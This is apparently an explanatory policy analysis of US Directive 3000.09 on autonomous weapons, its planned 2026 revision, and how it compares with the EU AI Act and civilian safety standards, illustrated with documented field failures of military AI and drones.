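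Finally, the services have to certify that operators have trained on the system. Their training and doctrine must ensure that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of its autonomy in realistic conditions, including under enemy action. Commanders must then use each weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing and training. These requirements are sound, and nearly all of them were already in the Department of Defense's 2012 text, but twelve years later Gettysburg went into action after a two-day group exercise.

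### No numbers in the public text

The directive sets no numerical standard for how robust or transparent a weapon has to be. It uses the words "sufficient", "appropriate" and "acceptable" instead. The closest it comes to a numerical standard is in the duties of the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees research priorities that include establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Individual weapons programmes may well have their own numerical requirements, but the directive does not require anyone to publish them.

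One reasonable argument for leaving numbers out is that an error rate that is tolerable under heavy missile attack can be disastrous in crowded airspace. The department could still have required each programme to set an error threshold for stated conditions and tell crews what it was. Without such a rule, the approving officials decide what "sufficiently robust" means, and soldiers can't infer how often a weapon errs from its compliance with the directive.

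### Who approves a weapon, and which weapons skip the review

Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that the word "review" refers to several different processes. Since 1974, Pentagon lawyers have reviewed whether each new weapon could be used lawfully. Test and evaluation establishes what the weapon can do. Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review of whether an autonomous weapon satisfies Pentagon policy.

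The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the senior review before a weapon enters formal development and again before fielding. The research and engineering chief joins them for the first review and the acquisition chief for the second. The first review covers the design, the test plans, the risks to people and objects that are not targets, and a preliminary legal opinion. In the second, the officials verify, among other things, that testers have assessed the weapon against possible enemy action, that operators and commanders are using adequate training, and that the interface meets the clauses above. They also check for a monitoring regime that can identify changes in the environment, the incoming data or the weapon's use that might cause failures. This check, new since 2012, is the directive's main protection against distribution shift after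 a weapon enters service.

Many weapons never go through this process. The table sets out how the 2023 text treats some typical cases.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone that selects and strikes targets on its own | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Supervised gun or missile battery defending a crewed ship or a base against fast or massed attack by missiles or other equipment | Yes | No |
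| Supervised weapon defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment | Yes | No |
| Missile that homes in on a target a person has picked | Yes | No |
| Autonomous jammer that acts only on equipment, without lethal or physical force | Yes | No |
| Unarmed supply truck or scout drone | No | No |
| Cyber tool | No | No |
| Stand-alone software that recommends targets | Apparently not, since it is not a weapon | No |

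The second row covers Phalanx and Patriot in their automatic modes. The Department of Defense exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review but not from the requirements for robustness, interfaces and training. The reasons are that these weapons have long been in service, attacks come too fast for a person to approve each shot, and a crew is there to intervene. The accidents of 2003 weaken the last reason, because the supervising crews did not recognise the false targets in time. The exemption removes senior review from a class of weapon with a known record of friendly fire.

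The exemption has also grown. In 2012 it covered the static defence of crewed installations and the onboard defence of crewed platforms. It now also covers networked defence, in which the weapon can be away from the base or ship it protects, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Neither version exempts weapons that select people as targets. Someone has to document the decision that a weapon is exempt, which leaves a record for a later investigator.

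The gap is wider for systems outside the directive. An unarmed driverless truck can kill the soldiers riding in its convoy, and an error in a target list can send a missile to the wrong building. The directive's interface clauses cover software that is built into a weapon and cues or prioritises targets for its operator, but they don't cover the truck or stand-alone targeting software. The 2020 ethical principles apply more broadly to the department's AI. They require auditable methods and "appropriate understanding" among relevant personnel, but they do not require senior review.

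The directive requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Wood and Hamilton note that even small changes to a model's training data can shift its behaviour significantly, in ways that are hard to interpret. An engineer may regard retraining a target-recognition model on new images as routine maintenance, even though the operator may then find that it behaves like a new weapon. The directive requires testing of such changes even without a new senior review, but does not specify how large a change must be to require one.

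In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 text excluded the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 text dropped that exclusion, but other paragraphs still require a legal review, and the waiver doesn't cover those paragraphs or the clauses on robustness and transparency. A weapon that skips the senior review therefore has to meet the same standards, with fewer people checking that it does. According to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, Congress has since required the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. The Institute for Law & AI lists this waiver policy among the notable provisions of the 2026 defence act.

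How the senior review works in practice is hard to judge. In 2022, the directive's tenth year, Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. The services could have been building no weapons that needed it, designing weapons to fit the exemptions, or avoiding such weapons because of the prospect of review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that, after the rewrite, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. In June 2026 the department was still "largely unforthcoming", according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Keeping the number of approved or rejected weapons secret is harder to defend than keeping a weapon's weak points secret, because it is less clear what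 an enemy would learn from the number.

### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, so the Pentagon's 90 days to update the directive ran out on 3 September. The memorandum also ordered a review every year after that, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The yearly pace is new, but the 2012 text already had an expiry date, and officials had to reissue it or certify it as current within five years.

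The White House requires the new directive to be consistent with the memorandum's policy that AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". That policy does not list transparency or auditability, so wording on them would be easier to cut than wording on robustness. The Pentagon can still keep the 2023 clauses on transparent technology and status feedback, and the controllability requirement gives it some reason to. The memorandum also orders training for personnel on what AI can and cannot do.

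The administration wants the military to adopt AI faster. Its memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that kept the most advanced tools from troops, while competitors fielded autonomous systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It argues that AI can protect American forces and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the Biden administration's memorandum, which NSPM-11 replaced, had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". Neither document gives an example of a weapon that Directive 3000.09 delayed.

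Wood and Hamilton make a better argument for speed, though they do not favour simply cutting the rules. Models benefit from retraining on current battlefield data, but the testing that a review depends on can take longer than building the next version. A slow review can therefore make a weapon less robust, because the enemy may have changed tactics since the approved version was trained. Removing paperwork would not solve this, because the testing itself takes the time. Wood and Hamilton also warn that many rules that look needless exist because of past accidents, some of them fatal. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. The companies would decide whether to ask for advice, so the benefit would depend on how willing they were to hear about problems early.

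A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps combat veteran, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that an update that significantly weakened safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. He wrote that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights there after such an incident, and that this possibility makes an adversary more likely to cause one deliberately by manipulating systems the Pentagon has fielded in haste.

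By this argument, robustness has to mean more than a good average record. Such a record offers little protection against an enemy with this aim, who needs only a single spectacular error and does not have to defeat the weapon across the battlefield. Gallego asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and the recommendations of decision-support systems. He was writing about a deadline and a set of aims, before any draft was public, so his letter cannot show that the revision will weaken anything. But the White House's instruction to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" does not specify which barriers are unnecessary.

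The September deadline has passed, and no revised directive was publicly available in early December 2026. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 text as in force. The Pentagon may have completed a new version without releasing it, though it published both earlier versions.

Meanwhile the department is reorganising to field these systems faster. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and an internal memo obtained by DefenseScoop sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing authorities to the command if Congress does not pass the legislation it needs. The people who will operate these systems have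 no public date for the rules.

### The Senate's draft law

Congress may settle some of this. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence act on 10 June, five days after the memorandum. According to Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out part of what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end an engagement. The system would have to include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind its target selection. The draft would also make the senior review, now departmental policy, a legal duty.

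A separate provision would create a repository of incidents, including system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most valuable part for crews. A shared record might have alerted someone to the fleet's identification faults before Gettysburg fired on friendly jets, but only if crews had reported the faults and someone had read the reports, and that process had already broken down on Gettysburg. The requirement to record the basis for target selection addresses the missing data that often kept investigators from establishing causes after the 2003 war.

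The draft also does not detail what human judgment would look like, NOTUS reports, although it would require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress and share details of its safety testing. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added language meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). "Ultimate" responsibility could belong to a commander who never saw the target. The framework also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm that weapons are robust, but the Pentagon's budget request this year would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

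The draft still supports the use of autonomous weapons. Liang notes that it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and would set up a command for robotics. It also includes a bipartisan proposal from Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, for the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the retention of essential military skills, some of which Patriot officers had lost before the 2003 war.

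The House committee's less detailed version, approved on 5 June, would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would leave the department more discretion over the result. Liang wrote in the July/August 2026 issue of *Arms Control Today* that it was uncertain whether the Senate language would win final passage. Until Congress enacts that language, these protections depend on a directive that the department can rewrite on its own.

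### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

American personnel often fight beside allies, and another country's missile killed the Tornado's crew. Allied rules use similar language. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, a Ministry of Defence rulebook for AI from November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A broader British policy document refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

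All three documents leave the meaning of "appropriate" to be decided case by case. They differ more in scope, since the British publication and the NATO principles cover military AI in general, including decision-support software, which the Pentagon's 2023 directive leaves out. NATO lists explainability and traceability as a separate principle, alongside reliability and governability, which puts its list closer to the Pentagon directive than to the four words in NSPM-11. The NATO principles are brief, though, and member states apply them through their own procedures, so they give a pilot flying near an ally's air-defence battery no assurance about how that battery was tested or what its crew can see.

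Disagreement is widest at the United Nations. The Cove reports that 42 states, not including Australia, issued a joint statement in favour of "meaningful human control" in September 2025. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty, and the United States has generally preferred nonbinding measures.

Russia has resisted binding rules, arguing in its papers for the talks that existing international law already covers these weapons. China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly in a 2022 working paper for the talks, describing them as lethal, free of human control for the whole mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in effect, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. A weapon with a working off switch would seem to fall outside that definition, even if its crew could not tell when to switch it off.

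## How do these requirements differ from civilian ones?

Civilian rules also call for robustness and transparency, and in places they are more detailed than the Pentagon's. The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive civilian law, but it does not cover military systems. Engineers of automated cars follow separate safety standards. Both sets of rules mostly deal with machines that someone can stop safely and that few people are trying hard to defeat. Many of the differences between civilian and military requirements arise because neither condition is dependable in war.

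### Where European law stops

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. Recital 24 justifies it by describing international law as the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI used with lethal force. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, warns that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security in practice.

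Because the exclusion depends on use, the Act can cover a drone for one task and not for another. A civilian search drone that an army buys for a military operation is outside the Act. If the army then uses the drone to look for flood survivors, the Act applies under the recital, and the army has to ensure that the drone complies with any rules for that kind of system. A company that sells the same model to both soldiers and police is within the Act's scope from the start.

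The Act's main technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or policing. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 13* requires the provider to give users instructions that state how accurate and robust the system was in testing, and which foreseeable circumstances could change that. *Article 14* requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, override it and stop it in a "safe state". *Article 15* requires systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to resist attacks such as inputs designed to cause a mistake.

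"Appropriate" is as vague here as in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and neither text sets an error rate. But the European provider has to declare one, which the directive does not require. If a Patriot crew in 2003 had received instructions of this kind, and the manufacturer had foreseen the problem, the crew could have read that the anti-radiation missile category was wide enough to include a jet coming in to land.

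The Pentagon's requirements have gaps but are already in effect, while the European requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

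### Safety standards for cars and for weapons

The AI Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to the laws of their own sectors. Engineers working on automated driving rely on several voluntary standards. ISO 26262 covers harm from faults, such as a brake controller that stops working. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a camera cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such errors and classify driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. They then test and redesign the car to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios.

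UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It asks the developer for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The developer has to keep checking that argument against experience on the road. UL 4600 does not set a pass mark.

The American military's counterpart is MIL-STD-882E, which Directive 3000.09 cites for system safety. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a revision from September 2023 as the current version. Under the standard, engineers identify hazards, eliminate those they can and reduce the risk from the rest. An official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, this process must cover AI, uncrewed systems and autonomous weapons. It therefore applies to a driverless supply truck, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

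According to a tutorial from NDIA, an American defence industry association, the standard classes a hazard as "catastrophic" if it could cause a death or a loss of at least $10 million. The loss of the jet that USS Gettysburg shot down would qualify, although both aviators survived, and so would the loss of an airliner with 290 people on board. The severity scale helps decide which hazards need the most attention, but it cannot rank one catastrophic hazard above another.

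The standard also uses the word "autonomous" differently from the directive. MIL-STD-882E classes software as autonomous if it controls hardware and nobody has a planned way to detect a problem and intervene safely. In the directive, the term depends on who selects the target. Under the standard, a driverless truck with no means of intervention could therefore be autonomous, while an air-defence gun with an effective override might not be. A reader using both documents could easily misjudge how much supervision a system has.

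Military engineers borrow from civilian practice. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the military standard does little to define how strong the safeguards for each level of risk should be, and proposes using the car standard to fill the gap. A Pentagon working group has also been considering whether non-government standards could meet the department's needs, according to slides from an NDIA event.

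### When the enemy causes the failure

Civilian rules tend to separate accidents from attacks. The car standard ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to a separate car standard. The AI Act covers faults and inconsistencies under robustness, and manipulation by "unauthorised third parties" in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a similar distinction among researchers, in which non-adversarial robustness often concerns distribution shift and adversarial robustness concerns deliberate interference.

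The Department of Defense defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended. The listed causes include jamming, decoys, human error, coding errors, enemy infiltration of the supply chain and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Under this definition, a missile drawn to a plywood tank has failed even if its sensors and software worked perfectly.

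Under the directive's broad definition, drones lost to jamming count as failures and belong in a weapon's record, though a manufacturer might want to leave them out because the enemy caused the losses. The definition also covers "perceived" failures. If a crew switches off a working weapon because a confusing display makes it look broken, the crew loses its protection just as it would after a real fault.

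A carmaker that learns to handle snow and glare keeps most of the benefit, because these conditions do not adapt to a better camera the way an enemy does. Civilian systems also face adaptive opponents, including fraudsters and hackers, but in war deception is normal and largely lawful, and a state may pay thousands of people to practise it.

Under the Department of Defense's definition, minimising failure does not mean never firing. Missed threats therefore matter too, since a battery that lets missiles through is not serving its purpose. The directive gives no method for weighing missed threats against mistaken firings.

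### When holding fire is also dangerous

An automated car that cannot interpret its surroundings can usually slow down and pull over. Article 14's safe halt depends on this kind of fallback. Some weapons have one, such as a loitering munition that can fly to empty ground. An air-defence battery under attack may have none, because holding fire lets a real missile through and firing may destroy a friendly aircraft. Civilian aircraft share part of this problem because they cannot stop in mid-air, but their pilots do not also have to decide whether to shoot down another aircraft.

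A standard result from decision theory shows how to choose between two dangerous options. Let p be the probability that a track is a real threat. C_miss is the cost of letting a real threat through, and C_false is the cost of firing at something harmless. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Firing is the better choice when the first is larger:

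p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 percent, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and 20 ÷ 21, or about 95 percent, if a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss.

One battery may need both thresholds within a week. On Monday night, commanders expect missiles with chemical warheads and have ordered all friendly aircraft to stay away. A false target is probably radar clutter, so firing at it wastes an interceptor. On Thursday night, allied jets are returning from a raid, and the only likely attackers are small drones that nearby guns can handle. A false target may now be an allied jet with two people aboard.

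The next table applies both thresholds to three alarms from the earlier invented example of air traffic.

| Alarm | Chance that it is real | Monday (threshold 5%) | Thursday (threshold 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded sky, no further check | 20% | Fire | Hold |
| Crowded sky, after an independent second check | 83% | Fire | Hold |
| Heavy missile attack | 99% | Fire | Fire |

The first two alarms call for opposite responses on the two nights, although the evidence about each track is the same. Using the wrong threshold can greatly increase the loss. In the crowded-sky example, 40 of the 50 alarms were false and 10 were real. With Thursday's loss values, firing at all 50 gives a loss of 40 × 20 = 800 units, and holding fire gives a loss of 10. With Monday's, firing gives a loss of 40, and holding fire gives a loss of 10 × 20 = 200.

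The formula is simpler than a real engagement. It assumes that every interceptor works. If interceptors stop only half the missiles they are fired at, shooting prevents only half the damage, and Monday's threshold rises from about 5 to about 9 percent. The crew may also be able to wait a few seconds for better evidence, and a second battery further back makes a miss less harmful. The probability itself may be wrong, especially if the enemy is manipulating the sensors.

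No commander can weigh lives this exactly, but any fixed rule for when to fire implies a ratio between the harm of firing wrongly and the harm of failing to fire, even if nobody chose that ratio deliberately. Patriot's broad criteria in 2003 worked like a low threshold for firing. They suited a war in which the main danger was missing an anti-radiation missile, but many friendly jets were flying when the crew shot down the Tornado.

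Crews therefore need to know which threshold is in use. Under a 95 percent setting, an alarm from a well-calibrated system is nearly certain to be real. Under a 5 percent setting, most alarms may be false, and the crew should look for other evidence if there is time. If the icon looks the same under both settings, a crew new to the battery cannot tell how far to trust an alarm. The commander should choose the setting, since the consequences of an error depend on the mission, and the display should show the setting in words such as "missile attack expected" or "friendly aircraft returning".

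Engineers who design automatic brakes face the same trade-off between missing a pedestrian and braking for a shadow. But the relative severity of those errors changes little from day to day, so engineers can set a threshold at the factory and the driver rarely needs to think about it.

### Users who cannot decline

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can decide "in any particular situation" not to use them. It does not give employees a right to refuse their employer's software. A soldier may have discretion over a particular shot but no choice about using the system, because a commander can order a crew to run a battery in automatic mode and refusing a lawful order is an offence. Similarly, a soldier who distrusts a driverless convoy generally can't choose other transport, as a civilian who distrusts a driverless taxi can.

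The person who accepts a risk is also often not the person exposed to it. A 2013 Pentagon rule, quoted in slides from NDIA (2014), required officials to accept known hazards formally before exposing people to them. Only the most senior acquisition official in each service or agency could accept high risks, while programme managers could accept medium and low ones. Under MIL-STD-882E, a representative of the user command must concur before officials accept a serious or high risk, but individual crew members have no veto. Since crew members cannot opt out, they need honest information about a system's limits before they depend on it.

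Militaries have an advantage over civilian providers in reducing automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The AI Act requires providers to help users stay aware of the bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. A software company has little control over a customer's staffing or workload. An army writes the orders, runs the training and sets the shifts, so it can change most of the conditions that cause the bias. The directive's duties on training and doctrine reflect that control, but an army can also use it badly, as it did when it trained Patriot crews to trust the system.

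### What outsiders can find out

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person significantly harmed by a high-risk system's output can obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant, for example, could use this right. The article covers only certain listed uses, which do not include cars, so it would not apply to a pedestrian hit by an automated car.

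Directive 3000.09 gives no comparable right to anyone near a weapon, such as civilians and allied aircrew, or to the relatives of soldiers killed by friendly fire. Britain published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss, but the directive would not have required the United States to publish one.

Secrecy explains part of this difference, since an enemy could exploit a published list of weak points. But secrecy is a poor reason to keep that list from crews. Article 13's instructions go to the organisation using the system and need not be public, and a military could put the same information in a classified manual.

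Military incident reports are also shared less widely than civilian ones. Once the high-risk rules apply, European providers will have to report serious incidents to a public authority. For some systems that authority is the EU's AI Office, which can inspect premises and order a company to keep its records. The AI Office must publish its non-compliance decisions and name the companies involved. Military investigators usually report up their own chain of command, which decides what to release. The Navy released its Gettysburg findings about a year after the shootdown. If an ally's ships had had the same identification fault, that ally would have depended on the Navy to share what it knew.

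Reports of near misses matter more to militaries than to civilian operators because militaries have less data. A navy that keeps a near miss to itself withholds a large share of the available evidence. Driverless taxi fleets cover millions of miles a month on the roads where they will keep operating, while Patriot crews in the 2003 Iraq war faced only nine missiles that threatened the areas they protected. Exercises and simulations can add many more cases, but only with tactics that the designers have seen or imagined.

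### Who answers for a defective weapon

A person injured by a defective civilian product can often sue the manufacturer, which gives companies a financial reason to find defects and warn users about them. The EU's revised product liability directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

In the United States, this pressure is much weaker for weapons. Under the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States*, service members generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. In 1988 the Court extended protection to manufacturers in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because he could not get out through the escape hatch. A contractor can avoid liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them,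 and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition rewards disclosure to the government, which may not pass the warning on to the crew.

Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, because they arose from combat. The American government later compensated the families without admitting liability, and no court ruled on whether the Aegis displays were defective.

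The law of war applies instead of civilian rules. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Courts assess a commander's decision on the information reasonably available at the time. A crew that reasonably trusted a false display may have broken no law, and the manufacturer may owe nothing, even if the display was badly designed. The law of war also gives soldiers little protection from their own side's weapons.

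### Looser in some ways, stricter in others

The comparison below does not consistently support either critics or defenders of military rules. Critics sometimes describe these rules as weaker than civilian ones, while defenders point out that few civilian products go through so many reviews.

| Matter | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Directive 3000.09, for weapons | Stricter text |
|---|---|---|---|
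| Enemy action | Resist attempts to manipulate the system | Perform against adaptive adversaries and their practicable countermeasures | Directive |
| User training | Assign oversight to competent, trained people | Certify operators, and train them and commanders on limitations under enemy action | Directive |
| Error rates | Declare accuracy to users | No duty to declare a figure | AI Act |
| Checking a machine's identification | Two people must confirm a remote biometric match, with exceptions | No two-person rule | AI Act |
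| Explanation to people harmed | A right for certain listed uses | None | AI Act |
| Enforcement | Outside authorities can inspect and fine | The department supervises itself, with reports to Congress | AI Act |

The directive has stronger requirements than the AI Act for preparing a weapon and its crew for a hostile environment, but weaker ones for giving people outside the organisation some means of checking. Some of the AI Act's advantages would be hard to transfer to military systems. For example, two people cannot separately confirm a target when a missile is ten seconds away, though they often could when an analyst has an hour to review a target list.

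The requirement to declare error rates would transfer more easily to military systems. In its next contract, a defence ministry could require the manufacturer to declare error rates for each set of conditions in which it measured them. The AI Act's military exclusion does not prevent this.

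## What makes these systems fail in the field?

An error rate holds only for the conditions of the test. A targeting program tested on summer photographs may face snow, or trucks the enemy has repainted, in its first month of service. It can then make many more errors even though the software is unchanged. Other failures have little to do with AI. Some of the drones and boats that disappointed their users in 2025 had trouble with launch catapults, radio links or the connection between two companies' software.

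### Three ways to count errors

Let f be a recognition model, x a picture and y its correct label. The loss is 0 if the model's label, f(x), is right and 1 if it is wrong. E means the average over many pictures.

| Quantity | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on familiar data | E[loss(f(x), y)], with pictures like those used to build the model | How often the model errs in conditions it was built for |
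| Average error on shifted data | E[loss(f(x), y)], with pictures from somewhere else | How often it errs after the place, weather, sensor or enemy has changed |
| Worst-case error | E[max over d in D of loss(f(x+d), y)] | The share of pictures that at least one allowed change would make it get wrong |

D is the set of allowed changes, such as making each pixel very slightly brighter or darker. For every picture, "max" selects the most damaging change in the set.

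A low average error on familiar data is weak evidence about the other two quantities. One reason is that the average depends on how often each condition appears in the test. Suppose that a model mislabels 2 percent of vehicles in clear weather and 50 percent in snow. If 2 percent of the test pictures contain snow, its average error is

0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 50% ≈ 3%.

In a winter when 60 percent of pictures contain snow, the same model's average error is

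0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 50% ≈ 31%.

A test without snow would have shown an error of 2 percent, and nobody could have worked out the winter error from it.

Worst-case error can be far higher, because an enemy chooses changes deliberately. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, including trucks and aircraft. It got about 5 percent of ordinary test photographs wrong. When an attacking program could alter each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, which a person would barely notice, the error rose to about 96 percent. That figure is a minimum, because researchers can seldom calculate the true maximum. They search for damaging changes instead, and a better search may find more.

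Worst-case error also depends on which changes D includes. Tiny pixel changes are a suitable choice when an attacker can tamper with the digital image. A soldier hiding a truck can't edit the picture inside an enemy drone, but he can paint the truck white or park it under a tree. If D includes only tiny pixel changes, a model that withstands all of them may still miss the truck.

### New angles and snow

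In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental program for finding missiles. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the second sensor's data, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

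The 90 percent in the headline was Simpson's figure for the program's confidence in its own answers, though people sometimes cite it as the accuracy the Air Force expected. That confidence stayed at about 90 percent while three quarters of the answers were wrong, which worried Simpson more than the low accuracy did. The viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the test can't show which of them hurt performance more.

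Simpson blamed the training data, a problem that is hard for a military to fix. A carmaker that needs more pictures of pedestrians can send out more cars, but an air force can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missile launchers from every side. It may have a vast archive of overhead imagery and very little from other angles. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images generated from real ones.

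The other figures concern Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, and date from 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *NYT* relays a Bloomberg report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, and 30 percent in snow. These figures do not describe the software in use in late 2026. Without a matching figure for soldiers in snow, it is also unclear how much of the drop was due to the software and how much to snow hiding the tanks.

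### Jamming, and drones that guide themselves

Ukraine's drone units have adopted AI mainly to get past jamming. The operator picks a target on a screen, and the software tracks it by its appearance from one video frame to the next and steers the drone into it. This guidance is semi-autonomous because the operator selects the target.

Breaking Defense reported that in the winter of 2023 to 2024, after more than four months of trials at the front, neither Russia's nor Ukraine's AI drones seemed to have had a measurable effect. One analysis suggested that Russia had switched off the AI guidance in its Lancet attack drone. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that AI guidance has since "largely solved" the jamming problem. It spread through Ukraine's short-range attack drones in 2025, and in 2026 through fixed-wing drones that hit supply convoys up to about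 150 miles behind the front. *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, published by The Gaze, relays an interview in which a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex credited the added guidance for a hit on what appeared to be a tank about 20 kilometres away.

This evidence comes from users and reporters, and nobody has published a controlled comparison of drones with and without the guidance. But pilots whose drones used to fall out of the sky are in a good position to notice when that stops. Losses are still heavy. In October 2025, DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* put losses from electronic warfare and other causes at roughly 10,000 drones a month. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that AI was in use almost everywhere but that people had to allow for its mistakes.

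Some drones have performed poorly without ever using their planned AI functions. A German Defence Ministry presentation from November 2025, seen by Bloomberg and described by Kyiv Post, reported that only 25 percent of Helsing's HX-2 attack drones launched in front-line tests. The drones also lacked the components for all three planned AI functions: guidance in mid-flight, guidance onto the target and finding targets by camera. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) adds that, according to three of Bloomberg's sources, jamming near the front cut the drones' links to their operators.

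Militarnyi's *WELT* cites an investigation by the German newspaper WELT that put the accuracy of Helsing's HX-2 drone at 35.7 percent and attributed most of the misses to causes other than Russian air defences, including unstable video. It also reports that Bloomberg's sources traced the failed launches to the catapult. Helsing disputes this account. In Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, it says the drone hit its target at or close to 100 percent of the time in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, and that Ukraine has approved it for frontline use.

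Both sets of figures could be accurate. A test range in Kenya isn't exposed to Russian jamming, and a hit rate that counts only drones in flight leaves out failed launches, which matter to a unit that has carried the drones to the front.

Jamming also affects satellite navigation. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises a Reuters report that Ukrainian personnel found Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite signals. A drone can navigate without satellites by comparing what its camera sees with stored pictures of the ground. This method depends on the ground still looking as it did in the pictures, and snow or a week of shelling can change it.

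### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Some Russian drones now choose their own final target. On 6 July 2026 one of them killed three civilians near a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that drones of this type had cameras and a small commercial computer but no antenna for remote control. Investigators believe that an operator programs in a destination, such as a filling station, where the drone looks for an object it has been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank.

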